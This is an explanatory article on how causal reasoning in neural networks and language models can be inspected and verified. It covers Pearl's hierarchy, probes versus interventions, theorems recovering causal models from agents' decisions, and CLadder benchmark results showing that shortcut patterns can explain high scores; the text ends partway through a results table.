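# Causal reasoning in learned systems: how it can be inspected and verified

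## What causal reasoning is and what has to be checked

Causal reasoning means working out what would happen if someone acted, or what would have happened if something had been different. It goes beyond prediction. A falling barometer needle predicts a storm well, but holding the needle still would not prevent the storm.

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known kind, and people often ask them causal questions, such as whether a drug helps or why sales fell. A system may reach a correct answer by using a model of the causes, by repeating an answer from its training text, or by following some regularity that happens to work on familiar questions. These methods can give different answers to a new question, so it matters which one the system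 used and whether anyone outside it can check.

### Graphs, equations and three kinds of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) call seeing, doing and imagining in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. The first level, association, concerns whether A goes with B. The second, intervention, concerns whether changing A changes B. The third, counterfactuals, concerns whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case, given what happened in that case. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes the last two by time, since questions about interventions are usually about something one might do, while counterfactuals are about something already over.

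Pearl's theory uses a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and no loops. A structural causal model, or SCM, adds an equation for each variable. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) gives this equation as vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where paᵢ is the variable's direct causes (its "parents" in the graph) and uᵢ is an unobserved noise term that covers everything the model leaves out. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside. As *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes, this deletes every arrow that points into X and leaves the others alone, so X no longer depends on its usual causes.

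An invented example shows how much this changes. Let Z be whether a person exercises, X whether the person takes a certain supplement, and Y whether the person is in good health a year later. Exercise affects both supplement-taking and health, and the supplement affects health. Half the population exercises. Of those who do, 80% take the supplement; of the rest, 20% do. The chance of good health is

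P(Y=1 | X, Z) = 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.6Z

Someone with only records would compare takers with non-takers. Among the takers, 80% exercise, so their rate of good health is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.78. Among the non-takers, 20% exercise, so their rate is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.22. The observed difference is 0.56.

Suppose a trial assigns the supplement by coin toss. This removes the arrow from Z to X, and half of each group exercises. The rates become 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60 with the supplement and 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.40 without it, so the effect of setting X is 0.20. The other 0.36 of the observed 0.56 difference came from exercise. An insurer predicting who is healthy should use 0.56, but a person deciding whether to buy the supplement should use 0.20.

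An analyst can also get 0.20 from the records alone, by calculating the rates separately for people who exercise and people who don't, then averaging them, weighted by each group's share of the population. That calculation is right only if the graph is right. If the arrow between Z and X ran the other way, because taking the supplement led people to exercise, the records could be identical, but the total effect of the supplement would be the full 0.56. No one can tell from the records which graph is right, so a system that answers "0.20" has to get the direction of that arrow from another source.

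Counterfactuals need the equations as well. Suppose Y = 2X + U, and in one case X was 1 and Y was 3. Calculating what Y would have been if X had been 0 takes three steps, which *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) lists as abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the noise U from the observed values. Since 3 = 2 × 1 + U, U is 1. Action sets X to 0. Prediction recomputes the outcome with the same noise, giving Y = 2 × 0 + 1 = 1. If U averages zero across the population, do(X = 0) gives an average Y of 0. The counterfactual answer is 1 because it uses the noise inferred for this particular case.

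The observation usually gives only partial information about the noise. In the supplement example, one could model a person as healthy when a random number U, spread evenly between 0 and 1, is below 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.6Z. An exerciser who took the supplement and stayed healthy must have had a U below 0.9, but would have needed a U below 0.7 to be healthy without it. The chance that this person would have been healthy anyway is therefore 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, compared with 0.70 for all exercisers who don't take the supplement. A different equation could fit every probability in the example but give a figure other than 0.78.

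### What there is to look at inside a network

Most learned systems of interest are neural networks. A neural network turns an input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer gives the output. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the outputs fit the data. Nobody decides what an individual weight should represent. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, that people specify how such systems learn but not what they learn.

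A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. They differ from one input to the next, while the weights stay fixed after training. Anyone with full access to a network can read every activation and overwrite any of them during the calculation, which is far more access than a neuroscientist has to a brain. However, it is hard to know what the activations mean.

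The usual first tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some piece of information from a network's activations. To look for exercise (Z) in a network that processes health records, they would collect its activations on many records, train a probe to predict Z from them, and test the probe on records not used in training. If the probe does well, Z is decodable from those activations.

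A flexible enough probe can succeed by learning the task itself rather than reading the answer from the model's representations. Barez and colleagues describe a control task that guards against this. Researchers assign random labels to the inputs and train the same kind of probe to predict them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If a probe does almost as well on the random labels, its accuracy on the real ones mostly reflects its own capacity to fit labels.

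### Causality in the world and causality in the model

In experiments on neural networks, "cause" can refer to a relation in the world, such as exercise causing health, or to one inside the model, such as an activation causing an output. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, call the second "within-model causality". They contrast it with "behind-data causality", which concerns the outside processes that generated the data, to the extent that the network represents them and its computation depends on them. They also distinguish "represented causality", which concerns whether a model handles text about causes correctly or in a humanlike way.

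In the supplement example, an effect on a network's output can easily be mistaken for the supplement's effect on health. A network trained to predict health from X alone will, if training goes well, output 0.22 for non-takers and 0.78 for takers. Changing its input from X = 0 to X = 1 therefore raises the output by 0.56. This is a real causal effect on the output, but it overstates the supplement's effect on health by 0.36. If the network also receives Z, and the experimenter holds Z fixed, the same test gives 0.20, which matches the supplement's true effect. Both tests are equally sound as experiments on the network, and their results differ because only the second network's inputs include the common cause, Z.

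Some published applied papers treat feature attribution scores, which measure how much each input contributes to a model's prediction, as causal effects. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects examples, such as claims that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". Standard attribution methods do not support such claims without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) had already argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that users must choose what an attribution should be faithful to, and that the choice depends on the application. Their "true to the data" option accounts for correlations between features, but this does not make it faithful to the causes.

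*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) uses five small SCMs to show that attribution scores can lead someone to act on a feature that has no effect on the outcome and overlook one that has a large effect. In one SCM, the outcome causes the feature, as an illness causes a symptom. The predictor relies heavily on the feature, but changing it would not change the outcome. In another, a feature affects the outcome only through a second feature. Because the predictor already has the second feature, the attribution method gives the first a low score, even though changing the first would change the outcome a great deal.

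Work on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, has its own version of the problem. A transformer's attention patterns record which earlier positions in a text it draws on at each step. Mohammadpour and Franke discuss two earlier studies of them. Rohekar and colleagues used attention to estimate a causal model of the transformer's own computation, and Nichani and colleagues argued from attention that transformers can learn the causal process that produced their data. In both set-ups each item in a sequence depended only on the item a fixed number of places before it. Attention to the right position therefore looked like the causal graph of the data, by construction, and the two senses could not come apart. (Mohammadpour and Franke shuffle the order of the items in their own experiment for this reason.)

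### Four claims that need different evidence

"This system reasons causally" can mean that its answers to causal questions are right, that it holds a model of the causes, that it uses that model to answer, or that the explanation it gives describes the process it used. People confuse these meanings, but evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. What counts as "transparent" or "verifiable" also depends on which meaning is intended. A system is transparent in some respect if an outsider can see the part of it that the claim describes, and the claim is verifiable if an outsider can run a test that would give a different result if the claim were false.

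| Claim | What transparency requires | What verification requires |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are right | Open questions, assumptions and scoring; no access to the inside | An answer key from a known SCM, a valid derivation or an experiment |
| The system holds a model of the causes | Access to activations, and a stated list of variables and arrows to look for | A simple readout that recovers the causal structure in new cases and fails on controls |
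| The system uses that model to answer | Permission to overwrite activations as well as read them | Edits to the represented causes that shift the answers as the SCM predicts |
| The explanation shown is the process used | An explanation with steps definite enough to alter | Changes to a step, or to the computation it describes, that alter the answer to match |

Right answers are the easiest of these to test, but they reveal the least about how a system works internally. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a programmer could write a table listing the board position after every possible sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe. The table would never make a mistake, but it would be odd to say it had a model of the game. A table and a model differ in how they handle cases outside the table, so a test of answers reveals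 more about reasoning when its questions are new.

Correct answers to causal questions are also hard to obtain, because nobody can observe the same person's health in the same year both with and without the supplement. Astorga and colleagues get around this by writing SCMs as computer programs, so that running the program gives the correct answer to any question about that SCM. For questions about interventions and counterfactuals, they also have the language model predict every variable in the system, because it could guess a single value correctly by luck. However, these answers are correct only for an invented system. For a real supplement, the reference answer is only as reliable as the graph or trial it comes from.

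Li and colleagues give a testable definition of what it means for a system to hold a model: a simple function, such as a linear probe, must map the network's internal state to a simplified state of the world. They add two conditions to rule out trivial cases. An equally simple function must not be able to read the same information directly from the input, and the output must not already contain it. The input condition matters for claims that language models represent geography. Probes find geography in the models' activations, but simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of such facts, so it remains open how much of the geography comes from the networks' own computation.

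Their definition covers the state of the world but deliberately leaves out the effects of actions, and that omission is most of the problem for causal reasoning. If a probe can read Z and X from a network's activations, the network represents who exercises and who takes the supplement. But this doesn't show that anything in the network corresponds to the arrow from Z to X, or to the difference between 0.56 and 0.20. To show that, a researcher would need systems with different arrows and a readout that distinguished between them.

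A network does not necessarily use the information it holds, and Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, describe a case where relying on probes alone would have led a researcher to the wrong layers. They trained a twelve-layer image network to count up to ten black shapes on a grid, which it did without error. They then trained probes to read the count at different places in the network, and separately copied activations from the run on one image into the run on another to see whether the output changed. In the last layers, probes read the count from the positions of the shapes with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations did not change the output. In the middle layers, probes were much less accurate at the same positions, yet copying the activation of a single shape from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the network's answer from one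 to two, even though the same shape was already in the one-shape image.

This is one small network on an artificial task, but *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result after breaking activations down into separate features. Removing features that both the probe and the model's output depended on flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on. A null result is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that if performance survives the removal of some information, the network may carry a second copy elsewhere.

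A positive result also has limits. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which Radford and colleagues found a single unit in a text-generating network that tracked whether a product review was favourable. Fixing the unit's value made the network produce favourable or unfavourable text, depending on the value chosen. The unit affected the output, but it accounted for only one aspect of the text and could not determine which character came next.

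A system can also produce an explanation without using the process that produced its answer. Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Asked about the supplement, a model might write that exercise affects both variables, average over exercise and arrive at 0.20. Each line could be correct even if the number came from a memorised textbook problem. In the standard terms, which Barez and colleagues use, an explanation is plausible if it seems reasonable to people and faithful if it reflects the computation that took place. A reader who finds the written steps valid has good reason to accept the answer, wherever it came from, but has learned much less about what the system will do with the next question.

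Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that Pearl's levels also apply to evidence about the system itself. Their example is refusal, when a language model declines a harmful request. If a probe predicts refusal from the activations at some layer, refusal is decodable there, but this doesn't show that the layer computes it. If overwriting the activations makes the model refuse more often, the edit affects refusal under the conditions tested, but that isn't enough to identify *the* refusal mechanism. They regard counterfactual claims about networks as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for the narrowest kind, since researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed and everything else equal, which a doctor can't do with a patient. However, the rerun doesn't establish whether the activation represents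 what its label names.

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers on network internals with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports. A language model did most of the classifying under human supervision, and agreement among the seven models that repeated the work was only moderate. A more lenient coding lowers the figure to 47%. The figure depends heavily on how the study classifies verbs such as "encodes". It places them at the counterfactual level, but many researchers use them to mean only "is decodable from".

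## What can be proved about causal knowledge in a learned system

Some proofs set limits on what any learner can know about causes, however it works and however much data it has. Others show that a system that does well enough in enough situations must have learned something about causes. Both kinds of proof depend on assumptions that matter a great deal when the proofs are applied to real systems.

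### What data leave open

In the supplement example, graphs with opposite arrows fitted the same records. The same problem arises with two coins. Suppose X is a fair coin and Y copies X, or instead that Y is the fair coin and X copies Y. In both cases, X and Y are both 1 half the time and both 0 half the time. But if someone sets X to 1, Y is certain to be 1 in the first case and has only a 50% chance of being 1 in the second. Collecting more records can't distinguish the two models, because any set of records is equally likely under both.

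Measuring a third variable may not help either. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two chains that produce identical records. In the forward chain, X affects Z and Z affects Y, and the reversed chain runs from Y through Z to X. Each link sometimes flips the value it passes on. If each link does so 10% of the time and X is set to 1, Y equals 1 in 82% of cases in the forward chain and 50% in the reversed one.

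An experiment on X would tell these models apart, but experiments leave many counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose a trial assigns a treatment X by coin toss, Y is survival, and U is a hidden fair coin. In one model Y = U, so the treatment does nothing. In the other Y = X xor U, meaning that Y is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1, so the treatment saves everyone with U = 0 and kills everyone with U = 1. Both models give a survival rate of 50% with or without the treatment, and no other experiment on X and Y separates them. If a patient went untreated (X = 0) and survived (Y = 1), then U was 1 in both models. With the treatment, this patient would have survived if Y = U, but died if Y = X xor U.

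Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their causal hierarchy theorem that these examples are typical of the gaps between Pearl's levels. Even complete records never determine the effects of interventions, because for any SCM there is another over the same variables that produces the same records but different effects. If the variables are correlated, for instance, one can write a second SCM in which a single hidden cause produces all the correlations and no observed variable affects any other. For some SCMs, the effects of interventions do determine the answers to all counterfactual questions, but an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of these. Ibeling and Icard (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, where they find that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a set of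 SCMs that is "meager", a topological notion of smallness.

The model in which Y copies a fair coin X is one of the exceptions. An experimenter who sets X and always finds Y equal to it has ruled out noise in Y's equation, and can therefore work out the counterfactuals. Computer programs and board games are often free of noise too, so a result that holds for "almost all SCMs" need not hold for almost all the systems people care about.

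Causal inference is still possible under the theorem. In the supplement example, the right graph and the records alone gave the correct answer of 0.20. Under milder assumptions, an analyst can recover parts of the graph from records. But more data or computing power can't replace the assumptions. Unless it is right by luck, a learned system needs information about interventions or assumptions about the causes to give correct causal answers about a noisy system.

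### Pearl's argument about prediction, and a reply

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) argued that machine learning systems worked "almost exclusively" in a statistical, model-free mode. Such systems, he wrote, cannot reason about interventions or retrospection, and so cannot be the basis for strong AI. They would need a model of reality like those used in causal inference.

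The hierarchy theorem supports this for a system that learns only from passive records of the variables it will be asked about. A network that fitted the supplement records perfectly would still have no basis for choosing between 0.56 and 0.20.

Language models are also trained to predict, but they predict text, and text can describe experiments. For example, a model might read, "In the trial, 60% of people assigned the supplement were healthy a year later, compared with 40% of the others." This sentence reports the result of an intervention, even though the model itself has not intervened on anything. The theorem's limits depend on which level the information belongs to, whether the learner ran the trial or read about it. Text can also supply assumptions. "People who exercise are more likely to buy supplements" gives the direction of an arrow in a causal graph, from exercise to buying supplements.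 Butkus and Kriegeskorte have tested this argument by training a transformer on artificial text about known causal systems.

Text about counterfactuals is weaker evidence. A doctor who says how an untreated patient would have fared with treatment is drawing a conclusion from their own model, which may be wrong. Text about computer programs is an exception, because a programmer can rerun a program with one input changed and report what happened.

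The reply shows that the information can be in the training data, but not that a system extracts it or combines a trial result from one document with an arrow from another. Training on prediction also rewards a model for reproducing common causal mistakes. Pearl's argument establishes less than its wording suggests, because it covers only learners that receive association-level data and no assumptions. That excludes language models. It also excludes systems that act and observe the results, since Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions, at the level of intervention. So training on prediction alone is a poor reason to deny that a language model has causal knowledge, and the presence of an answer in its training data is an equally poor reason to claim that it does.

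### What good decisions under change reveal

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that, under certain conditions, a capable system can't manage with rules of thumb alone and must know some causes. The hierarchy theorem doesn't imply this.

They consider an agent that makes one decision and receives a payoff, which depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. The agent's regret is the average payoff of the best possible decision rule minus the average payoff of its own. The environment then shifts, perhaps because everyone in a population starts taking a drug, and the agent learns what has shifted. If its regret stays below some small bound δ across a large enough set of shifts, then an outsider can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from its decisions alone. The proof needs the following assumptions:

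- The agent does well under every "local" intervention on every variable in the environment, and under every random mixture of these. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as fixing it, flipping it or adding 2.
- The decision doesn't affect any environment variable that the payoff depends on. Diagnosis usually fits this condition, but steering a car doesn't.
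- The best decision depends on the environment, so no single rule is best everywhere.
- The list of variables includes all common causes, though the agent need not observe them all.
- The environment isn't one of a measure-zero set of finely tuned exceptions. In one of these, a variable changes the spread of the payoff but never its average.

The outsider must also know the list of variables and the payoff for each outcome.

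An invented example shows how the reconstruction works. An insurer's program decides whether to offer a customer cover. Offering cover earns 1 if the customer stays healthy and loses 1 otherwise, and declining earns 0. To find out what the program has learned about the supplement, an outsider tells the program that this customer will be made to take it. The customer's true chance of staying healthy is then 0.60, so offering cover earns 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 on average.

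One decision to offer reveals only that the program expects a profit. To find out how much, the outsider mixes in a second possibility. With probability q the customer takes the supplement, and otherwise the customer is certain to fall ill. Offering now earns

0.20q − (1 − q) = 1.20q − 1

which is positive only when q is above 0.83. The outsider varies q, finds that the program switches from declining to offering at 0.83, and works back to the 0.20 and so to the 0.60. The same procedure with the supplement withheld, mixed this time with certain good health, gives 0.40. The two rates differ, so supplement-taking affects health.

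A program that learned only the correlation would expect a rate of 0.78. It would switch at q = 0.64 and lose money on customers with q between 0.64 and 0.83, by as much as 0.23 each. A regret bound below 0.23 rules out such a program.

The outsider can then work backwards from the payoff to earlier causes. Setting both exercise and the supplement gives the health rate for each combination, which for exercisers is 0.90 with the supplement and 0.70 without. Next the outsider sets only exercise. The switching point now gives a health rate of 0.86 for exercisers, so 80% of them must take the supplement. The same calculation gives 20% for non-exercisers, so there is an arrow from exercise to supplement-taking. The outsider can thus infer what influences supplement-taking from the program's decisions about cover, even though the program has never decided who takes supplements. Richens and Everitt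 regard this as the surprising part of their result.

If the agent is optimal, the reconstruction is exact for every variable that affects the payoff. If the agent has some regret, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the graph may lack some weak arrows but contains no false ones. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to choose well under all these shifts. The outsider recovers a graph with the probability of each variable given its direct causes, rather than a full SCM. This is enough to answer questions about interventions but not, in general, about counterfactuals.

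To demonstrate the method, Richens and Everitt generated 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes/no variables and a causal arrow between them. They simulated agents with different amounts of regret and tried to recover the arrow's direction from the agents' decisions. Even when regret could reach 30% of the payoff difference between an agent's two options, they recovered the right direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents were formulas that chose at random when the worse option was within the regret bound and otherwise chose the better one. The demonstration therefore tests the reconstruction but doesn't show whether training produces agents like these.

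The proof does not establish when the agent learned the model, because it takes the agent's decision rule after each shift as given, however the agent arrived at it. A doctor who moves to a new ward could find a good rule there by trial and error. The doctor's rules from many wards would reveal the causal model, even if the doctor had known none of it beforehand. The conclusion that a network with fixed weights "has learned" the model follows only if the network adapts from a description of the shift, without further training.

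Richens and Everitt also conclude that if the direction of a causal arrow can't be determined from the training data, no training method can guarantee low regret under all the shifts, because success would reveal the direction. This limit applies to a classifier trained on labelled records from one environment, however many there are, unless it has further assumptions. Adding unlabelled examples from shifted environments may be enough to determine the direction. For example, if a change in how common a disease is also changes how common a symptom is, the disease affects the symptom.

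### Agents that pursue goals

The 2024 theorem doesn't cover agents that change the environment their payoff depends on, such as one that steers a car or runs a business. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for such agents in environments with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The paper's "world model" is a table of the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state.

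Suppose an outsider wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door. The outsider gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: press the button 100 times and have the door open at most k times, or do the same and have it open more than k times. The agent must commit to one of these with its first action. A competent agent commits to "more than k" when k is small and to "at most k" when k is large. If it switches when k is about 30, the probability that a press opens the door is about 0.3.

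The accuracy of the recovered table depends on two properties of the agent. One is the number of steps n in the longest goals it can handle, and the other is its failure rate δ, the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. For a true probability P, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, n = 201 and δ = 0.1, that comes to about 0.05. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing can be recovered from agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can be optimal whatever the probabilities are.

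One test of the method used a trained agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely on some goals at every length tested, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their errors shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate in the formula. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small artificial environment, and the theorem doesn't explain it.

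The recovered table is causal in a narrower sense than the graph from the 2024 theorem. It gives the consequences of the agent's own actions but usually doesn't show how variables within the same state affect each other. An agent could know exactly what each of its actions leads to without knowing whether exercise leads people to take supplements or the reverse. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals.

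### From worst-case to average performance

Both theorems assume a limit on how badly the agent performs on any shift or goal in a family, so a single bad failure breaks the premise. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead assumes a limit on average regret. Nayebi calls the results selection theorems because they show that selecting agents for good performance on a set of tasks selects for particular internal structure. They also cover agents that choose partly at random.

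The proofs treat prediction as a choice between bets. Suppose one bet wins with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. An agent that picks the worse bet with probability w wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6w. Its regret, the fraction by which this falls short of the best possible probability, is 0.75w. If its regret is 5%, the agent picks the worse bet less than 7% of the time. But if the bets win with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, an agent can pick the worse one every time and have a regret of about 4%. Low average regret therefore shows that an agent distinguishes likely from unlikely outcomes, but shows little about whether it distinguishes outcomes with nearly equal probabilities.

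When the agent sees the whole state, Nayebi recovers the table of action probabilities with a small average error. To read the table as causal, he assumes that the agent's choice of an action is equivalent, or nearly equivalent, to an intervention that sets it. If a hidden factor influenced both the choice and the outcome, the table could be accurate about what usually follows an action but wrong about the action's effect. He also proves that counterfactuals cannot be recovered in general, using a version of the "Y = U" and "Y = X xor U" example in which the agent's action replaces X. They can be recovered only with further assumptions or when each action has a fixed result.

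Real agents rarely observe everything that matters. Richens and colleagues had left this case open, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses it for goals that the agent can fully observe, according to Nayebi. His own results concern what the agent's memory must contain. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets, an agent that stores them identically must lose on at least one. An agent with low enough regret must therefore store them differently.

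Simple bets don't reveal an agent's exact probabilities, because an agent that expects an outcome with probability 0.6 makes the same bet as one that expects it with probability 0.9. Nayebi therefore has the agent choose between a bet on the outcome and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeats this for K different lotteries. The average squared error of the recovered probability is then at most 2δ + 1/(4K²), where δ is the average regret. With ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05 if the agent has no regret, and at most 0.15 if its average regret is 1%.

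These are probabilities of what the agent will observe after a given series of actions. They aren't a graph of the hidden causes, and different sets of hidden causes can produce the same probabilities.

### What an inspector could learn

The theorems concern the second of the four claims in the previous section, that a system holds a model of the causes, but only in a weak sense of "holds". Richens and Everitt show that the agent's decisions across all the shifts are "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, so anyone who has the decisions can calculate the model. An enormous table listing the right decision for every shift would meet this standard, just as the tic-tac-toe table passes a test of correct play. The definition from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, by contrast, concerns the network's internal state. The insurer's program might contain nothing that corresponds to 0.60, which the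 outsider calculated from a long series of answers.

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a model exists in the agent's behaviour but doesn't show that the agent uses it, for planning or anything else. The proofs don't refer to activations, so the method works on a system whose weights are private. However, an inspector can't use the result to decide which layer to examine, and very different mechanisms inside a network could produce the same decisions.

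Richens and Everitt write that if a controller is capable and robust enough, "we can always extract an interpretable causal model" of what it controls, but this claim goes beyond their theorem in two ways. First, a controller normally changes the system it controls, which their second assumption excludes, although they expect the result to extend to such cases. Second, the recovered graph is readable because the outsider supplied the variables, with names such as "exercise" and "supplement". If nobody has listed a system's relevant variables, the theorem provides no way to find ones that a person would recognise.

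In some inspections, the agent's own causal model matters more than the true one. Richens and colleagues show that their procedure can also recover the agent's model, if one assumes that the agent acts consistently on it. For the insurer's program that learned only the correlation, the switching test would return 0.78 and expose the mistake. However, this approach assumes that the agent has a model, which the original theorem was meant to prove.

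### Whether any real system meets the premises

None of these proofs includes an example of a deployed system that satisfies its premises. The 2024 theorem requires low regret under every local intervention on every relevant variable. For a medical system, that would include populations in which nobody has a fever, or in which a disease has been removed from a randomly chosen half of the people. Even testing whether a system meets this requirement would be hard. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much.

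Regret is also hard to measure, because it requires knowing how well the best possible agent would do. An inspector who could calculate that for every shift would already have the causal model. But the inspector can bound regret without the model when an agent achieves a goal almost every time. No agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, so one that succeeds 95% of the time falls short of the best by at most 5 percentage points. If the agent succeeds only 60% of the time, the inspector can't tell whether the agent is poor or the goal is hard.

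The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of states. By Nayebi's account, the 2025 proof needs on the order of n × (number of actions) × (number of states)² test goals. With 20 states, 5 actions and n = 50, that is about 100,000. An environment described by 20 yes/no variables has about a million states and, with the same actions and n, would need hundreds of trillions. Nayebi's lotteries are more practical because an inspector can choose a few outcomes of interest, and he suggests them as a possible approach for frontier agents. Their guarantee still covers only the average over the situations the inspector tested.

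An inspector can use the theorems to look for gaps in a system's causal knowledge, even without meeting their full premises. If a system lacks causal knowledge that affects the payoff, it will choose badly under some shift, and the proof indicates where to look for that shift. For the insurer, any q between 0.64 and 0.83 distinguishes a program that has learned the effect of the supplement from one that has learned only the correlation. A wrong choice in that range is clear evidence of a gap. Choosing correctly rules out that particular mistake, but a program that declines everyone would also choose correctly there.

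## Tests by question and answer

Researchers most often test causal reasoning in language models by asking them causal questions and marking the replies against an answer key. As with the tic-tac-toe table, a right answer doesn't show how the model reached it.

### How CLadder builds a question

The best-known test of this kind is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. It is a program that generates questions, so researchers can always make new ones. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program picks a type of question, a causal graph and a set of probabilities, calculates the answer from them, and uses templates to put the question into English. The answer is always yes or no.

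Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a question in *METER*. A husband affects his wife and an alarm clock, and the wife also affects the alarm clock. The husband sets the alarm 77% of the time. It rings 76% of the time when he sets it and 26% of the time when he doesn't. Is the alarm more likely to ring than to stay silent? The chance that it rings is

0.76 × 0.77 + 0.26 × 0.23 ≈ 0.645

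so the answer is yes. The question begins with an instruction to imagine a self-contained world with no unmentioned factors, which stops a careful reader from objecting that something else might set off the alarm.

This question is at the level of association, and the calculation doesn't require the graph. A question about intervention might be whether making the husband set the alarm would make it more likely to ring. Nothing in the graph affects the husband, so the effect is 0.76 − 0.26 = 0.50. If he and the alarm had a common cause, the solver would need more probabilities and a weighted average like the one in the supplement example. A counterfactual question might be whether an alarm that rang would still have rung if the husband hadn't set it.

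### High scores and simple patterns

Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new CLadder questions of ten types and gave them to old and new models. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 55.5% right, little better than chance, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 got 71.0%. When allowed to reason before answering, GPT-5.5 got 94.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model they tested, got 93.5%.

They then trained a random forest, a standard classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to answer the same questions without reading them as language. It used features such as the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities in it, and whether it contained words like "increase" or "not". It scored 86.8% on questions held back from training.

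The forest does well because CLadder's templates leave regularities in the text. In most questions about the effect of an intervention, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the wording is "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer, even when there are seven probabilities. For the alarm clock, that comparison is also the correct causal calculation. CLadder has too few questions where the comparison and the correct calculation give different answers.

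Questions about collider bias are even easier. A collider is a variable with two causes, and looking only at cases where it has a particular value can make the causes seem related when neither affects the other. In CLadder, these questions are whether one cause affects the other, so the correct answer is always no, or always yes when the question is phrased as whether it does *not*. A solver can therefore get them all right from the wording.

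Language models can also quickly learn to answer CLadder questions. Clarke and colleagues trained four open models, with between 3 billion and 32 billion parameters, on CLadder's published questions. Before training, the models scored between 52.1% and 63.9%. After 2,000 examples all four scored above 80% on the new questions, and after 16,000 all scored above 94%. The small models improved about as fast as the large ones. The training rewarded only the final yes or no, so it gave the models no practice in working through a calculation.

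Newer commercial models may have had similar practice. Jin and colleagues published 41,748 sample questions with the generator, and many public repositories now hold copies. Clarke and colleagues cite another group's observation that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked. New questions from the generator don't solve this problem, because a model that has learned the generator's patterns can use them on questions it has never seen. GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on the new questions as on the published ones, which is evidence against word-for-word memorisation but not against learned patterns.

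### Whether the models use those patterns

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the most likely explanation for the high scores is that the models exploit patterns learned from CLadder data. Their own results by question type make this explanation less convincing.

| Solver | All ten types | Effect of an intervention | Collider bias | Noise-free counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 96.8% | 100.0% | 48.6% |
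| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 94.2% | 50.7% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 91.7% | 99.6% | 58.6% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 96.2% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 94.7% | 99.6% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 97.4% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | 93.5% | 99.1% | 69.7% | 93.4% |

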